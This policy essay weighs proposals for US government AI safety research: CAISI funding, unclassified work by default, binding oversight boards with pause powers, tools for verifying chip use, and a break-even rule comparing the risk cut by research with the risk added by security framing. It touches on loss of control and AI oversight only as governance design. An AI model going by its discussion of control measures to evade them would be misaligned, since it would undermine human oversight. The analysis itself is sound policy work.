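The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made 23 recommendations in August 2026 for managing AI systems that do AI research. It wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year, about eight times its present budget. IFP had earlier proposed spending that sum on a staff of 184, or roughly $457,000 per person. It also wants the White House to name the Commerce Department as the government's lead on frontier AI, while the NSA helps companies with security.

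Moving the work to a civilian agency doesn't make it independent. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI has no permanent head. The administration hired one director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the commerce secretary's family influenced his decisions. A civilian center would need some protection from its own department, such as a fixed term for its director.

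A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would instead have the Commerce Department write the regulations and the NSA review powerful models before release. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* says the reviews would cover abilities that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The article doesn't mention loss of control, the danger alignment researchers most want the government to examine.

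### Unclassified work by default

If research is unclassified by default, an official who wants to keep a result secret has to justify doing so. The default matters because classification tends to entrench itself, as Leicht explains in *Locked Down*. Once the important information is secret, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to act on it, and outsiders can't check whether that's true.

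Some tests do need secrecy because they require a model's weights or nuclear weapons design data. FAS would run these in an isolated facility built to withstand foreign intelligence services, and run less sensitive tests on the Energy Department's computers. The isolated facility could be small. FAS cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with 200,000 in one of xAI's data centers. IFP cites RAND estimates that a secure data center would cost $37–50 million for a trial version and $277–345 million at full scale. Most researchers would never need to enter the secure facility, so they could work without clearances.

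IFP responds to the concern that China would read the results by arguing that leading companies in both countries probably already understand most of the general science, though it accepts that some breakthroughs are too valuable to publish. This exception is sensible, but an official could stretch it to cover almost any good alignment method, so the law would have to specify who decides what to withhold and how researchers can appeal.

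### A protected safety budget

FAS wants Congress to give the center several years of funding in its own budget line, which would make it harder for managers to spend the money on something else. But to start the center quickly, FAS also suggests "reprogramming", or moving money that Congress provided for another purpose. A later official could use the same procedure to take money from the center, so the law should restrict such transfers.

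If Congress wants alignment research, it also has to name alignment research in the law. Under the FAS plan, 40–60% of the staff would do technical research, which includes model testing, alignment and interpretability. If spending followed staff numbers, technical research would get roughly $27–93 million a year. The center could spend nearly all of that on testing whether models help people make weapons and still follow the plan.

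A protected budget can't prevent spillover from the research itself. RLHF would have qualified as alignment research under almost any definition, and OpenAI still used it to build ChatGPT.

### Outside reviewers with clearances

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a much riskier program, in which the US government builds AGI itself. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether it should. Her seven safety features are rapid reporting of dangers, rules for pausing, an expert board, auditors, an office for intelligence and crisis planning, research on verification, and a plan for using AI systems as researchers.

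The board would consist mainly of civilian technical experts, and Congress would give it the power to stop the project from training or using a model. The project's teams would have to present evidence of safety before training a model, after the first stage of training, before using it internally, and before giving it access to more systems. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

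Hastings-Woodhouse's main precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. It has up to five expert members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The Energy Department has to answer its recommendations but can reject them. She wants her board's decisions to be binding, unlike the advice of the four physicists whom the government consulted on using the atomic bomb. But the choice of members matters at least as much as their powers. Those four physicists saw no good alternative to using the bomb, so a binding vote would probably have changed nothing.

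She also proposes a way to settle technical disagreements. A researcher who thought a method was unsafe could take the concern to three experts, ideally outside the researcher's chain of command, and stay anonymous by using a representative. This would help researchers whose complaints are scientific disagreements, which are outside an inspector general's role.

Gottheimer says that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and the clearances to replace government reviews. The government can grant the clearances, though that would still exclude most foreign experts. To increase capacity, Leicht wants a market of outside evaluators that grows faster than the government's own testing. A bill described in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* would start such a market by having CAISI license auditors and requiring frontier developers to hire them. The auditors would judge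 whether a company's precautions were adequate, but apparently couldn't force it to improve them. Because the companies would pay them, the auditors would also have a reason to be lenient.

### Research on verifying agreements

Six of IFP's recommendations would speed up research on ways to check how a company or country uses its AI chips. Four kinds of tool look promising:

- Meters could record a data center's power use, which may reveal whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.
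- Secure hardware inside a chip could prove certain facts about how its owner uses it.
- Inspectors could automatically rerun a small sample of the computations to see whether they match what the owner declared.
- A trusted AI system could read a rival's secret files, report only whether it had broken the agreement, and then wipe its own memory.

None of these is ready, and IFP optimistically estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on them. If each researcher costs $500,000 a year, which is also a guess, a field of 200 would cost $100 million a year.

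IFP wants CAISI and the AI industry to lead a consortium that would provide test hardware and run prize competitions. In the most ambitious competition, teams would get small clusters of chips and make mock agreements about using them. They could then win money by cheating without getting caught or by catching another team cheating. IFP also wants DARPA to build prototypes, as the agency did in Project Vela, which developed ways to check that the Soviet Union was obeying the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared data centers, since inspectors can't use meters to check buildings they don't know about.

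Hastings-Woodhouse would put this research in one of the Energy Department's laboratories, outside the secret part of an AGI project. Its staff would need less strict security clearances and could work with foreigners. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways of measuring nuclear explosions while their governments were still rivals.

Verification could matter a great deal in a race. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, each country holds back only if it is confident enough that the other will too, and good inspections could provide that confidence.

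IFP's report also contains measures that could make China less cooperative. It recommends extending the American lead from about eight months to as much as two years or more, mainly through stricter controls on chips and the machines that make them. IFP argues that this would give the United States more time for safety work and a stronger position in negotiations, but Chinese officials could easily see it as an attempt to win. According to Lau and colleagues, House leaders of both parties now support the push for chip restrictions in the defense authorization act. Passing those restrictions without funding the verification research would increase the rivalry while neglecting work that could help manage it.

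### An end date

FAS proposes that Congress authorize the center for five years. GAO would review it after three, and the National Academies would assess its science. The core functions would eventually become permanent, so the expiration date would mainly force a review. Congress often keeps funding programs after their authorizations expire, so such dates are less binding than they appear.

The review might also come too late. If Congress created the center in late 2027, GAO would review it in late 2030, two years after the date by which Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI research will be automated. Hastings-Woodhouse ties her reviews to events as well as dates. Under her proposal, teams would report whenever they increased their effective computing power by a set amount or found any of the dangerous abilities on a list. Any technician could stop a training run immediately, but longer pauses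 would need approval from more senior people.

Researchers, however, need to know that their funding will last. A reasonable compromise would be to fund the research for longer but let exceptional powers, such as the power to make companies hand over their models, expire quickly. Officials would then have to justify the powers again every year or two, and doctoral students wouldn't lose their grants if the officials failed.

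### A break-even rule

Suppose the research in a national security program cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by a fraction *r*, while the framing used to win its funding raises that risk by a fraction *q*, through hazards such as a faster race or the loss of scientific criticism. If the risk was *R* before, it becomes *R* × (1 + *q*) × (1 − *r*), which is lower only if *r* is greater than *q*/(1 + *q*).

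| If the framing raises the risk by | The new funding must cut it by more than |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |

The required cut is always smaller than the increase because the research also reduces the added risk.

Only money that wouldn't have come through civilian channels counts toward *r*. Suppose the risk is 10%, and ordinary civilian funding would have cut it to 9.2%. If the larger program's research would cut it to 8% instead, *r* is 13% (1.2 divided by 9.2), not 20%. If Congress used the new program as an excuse to cut civilian research, *r* would fall further. Similarly, *q* should include only the danger that the framing adds to the rivalry and secrecy that would have existed anyway.

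Someone unsure about *q* can use its average. If there is a 10% chance the framing starts a race that doubles the risk, and a 90% chance it does no harm, *q* is 10% on average. The research then has to cut the risk by more than 9%, even though the race will probably never happen. This assumes the research works equally well with or without the race.

### A favorable case and an unfavorable one

All the figures in this example are illustrative. The risk is 10% with no funding and 9.2% with ordinary civilian funding. In the favorable case, Congress uses the security argument to fund a civilian center that publishes most of its work and doesn't alarm China much. In the unfavorable case, the Pentagon runs a large secret program. Its research is less effective because few people can check or use it, and China responds by racing harder.

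| Illustrative program | Risk after the research alone | *q* | Final risk | Better than 9.2%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian center with open research | 8.0% | 5% | 8.4% | Yes |
| Secret Pentagon program | 8.5% | 25% | 10.6% | No |
| The Pentagon program, if it publishes its safety methods | 8.0% | 25% | 10.0% | No |
| The Pentagon program, if it stays secret but pays for verification | 8.5% | 10% | 9.4% | No |
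| The Pentagon program with both changes | 8.0% | 10% | 8.8% | Yes |

Together, the two changes are enough to make the Pentagon program worthwhile, though neither is enough alone. Publishing the research makes it more useful, and verification reduces the danger of the race.

The conditions might lose votes and therefore shrink the budget. With both changes, the program is still worth having if research on the smaller budget cuts the risk to 8.3%, because the framing's harm would then raise it to 9.1%. If the research could cut the risk only to 8.6%, the final risk would be 9.5%, and advocates would do better to rely on civilian funding.

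Nobody has measured *r* or *q* for a real program, and an enthusiast could choose numbers that justify almost anything. The rule is more useful for comparing two designs, since it's often clear which has the larger *q* even when the values are unknown. Small programs such as AI Forge are also easier to justify under the rule, because they add so little to the rivalry that even a modest gain in safety would probably be enough.

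### Who controls the framing

Advocates of defense-scale funding for AI safety may not get to choose how the program is designed. In November the Pentagon renamed its central AI office the Super Intelligence Office, and its head said the mission was to "ensure decisive military superiority across every domain", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the president has said his Super Intelligence Force will consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups as well as AI companies. After consulting them, its members could still decide that the main danger is falling behind a rival.

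Leicht thinks nobody can stop governments from treating AI as a security matter, because the dangers are real and officials have strong reasons to want control. When the investor David Sacks fought the original version of the June order on cybersecurity, he won only a short delay and a shorter review period for new models. Leicht therefore recommends dividing power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside groups. He cites METR and Redwood Research, independent safety groups that investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack. Many safety advocates would have trusted an investigation by an intelligence agency less. People who want AI to spread quickly also distrust concentrated power, so he sees a possible coalition between them and safety advocates.

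If Leicht is right that this will happen anyway, advocates who use security language add little to *q*. They may also add little to *r*, because officials who already want a program will decide what it pays for. In an earlier essay, Leicht also blamed safety advocates for helping to bring about the security takeover. To the extent that they did, some of the harm belongs in their *q*.

Advocates have the most influence before Congress votes, when they can still withdraw their support. Any protections they win also need to be written into law. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, so it could undo an official's promise to publish research or protect the research budget.

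The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, Lau and colleagues report, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and neither majority is large enough to override a veto. Obernolte's bill on CAISI, which Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) covered in June, will expire in January with the current Congress unless it passes first. Advocates will therefore need to win Republican votes or attach their proposals to a bill the president wants to sign.

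Waiting for a disaster would make the money easier to get, but it probably wouldn't make the conditions on that money easier to get. Leicht argues that late legislation tends to give the executive more power, and cites the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in a hurry after September 11.
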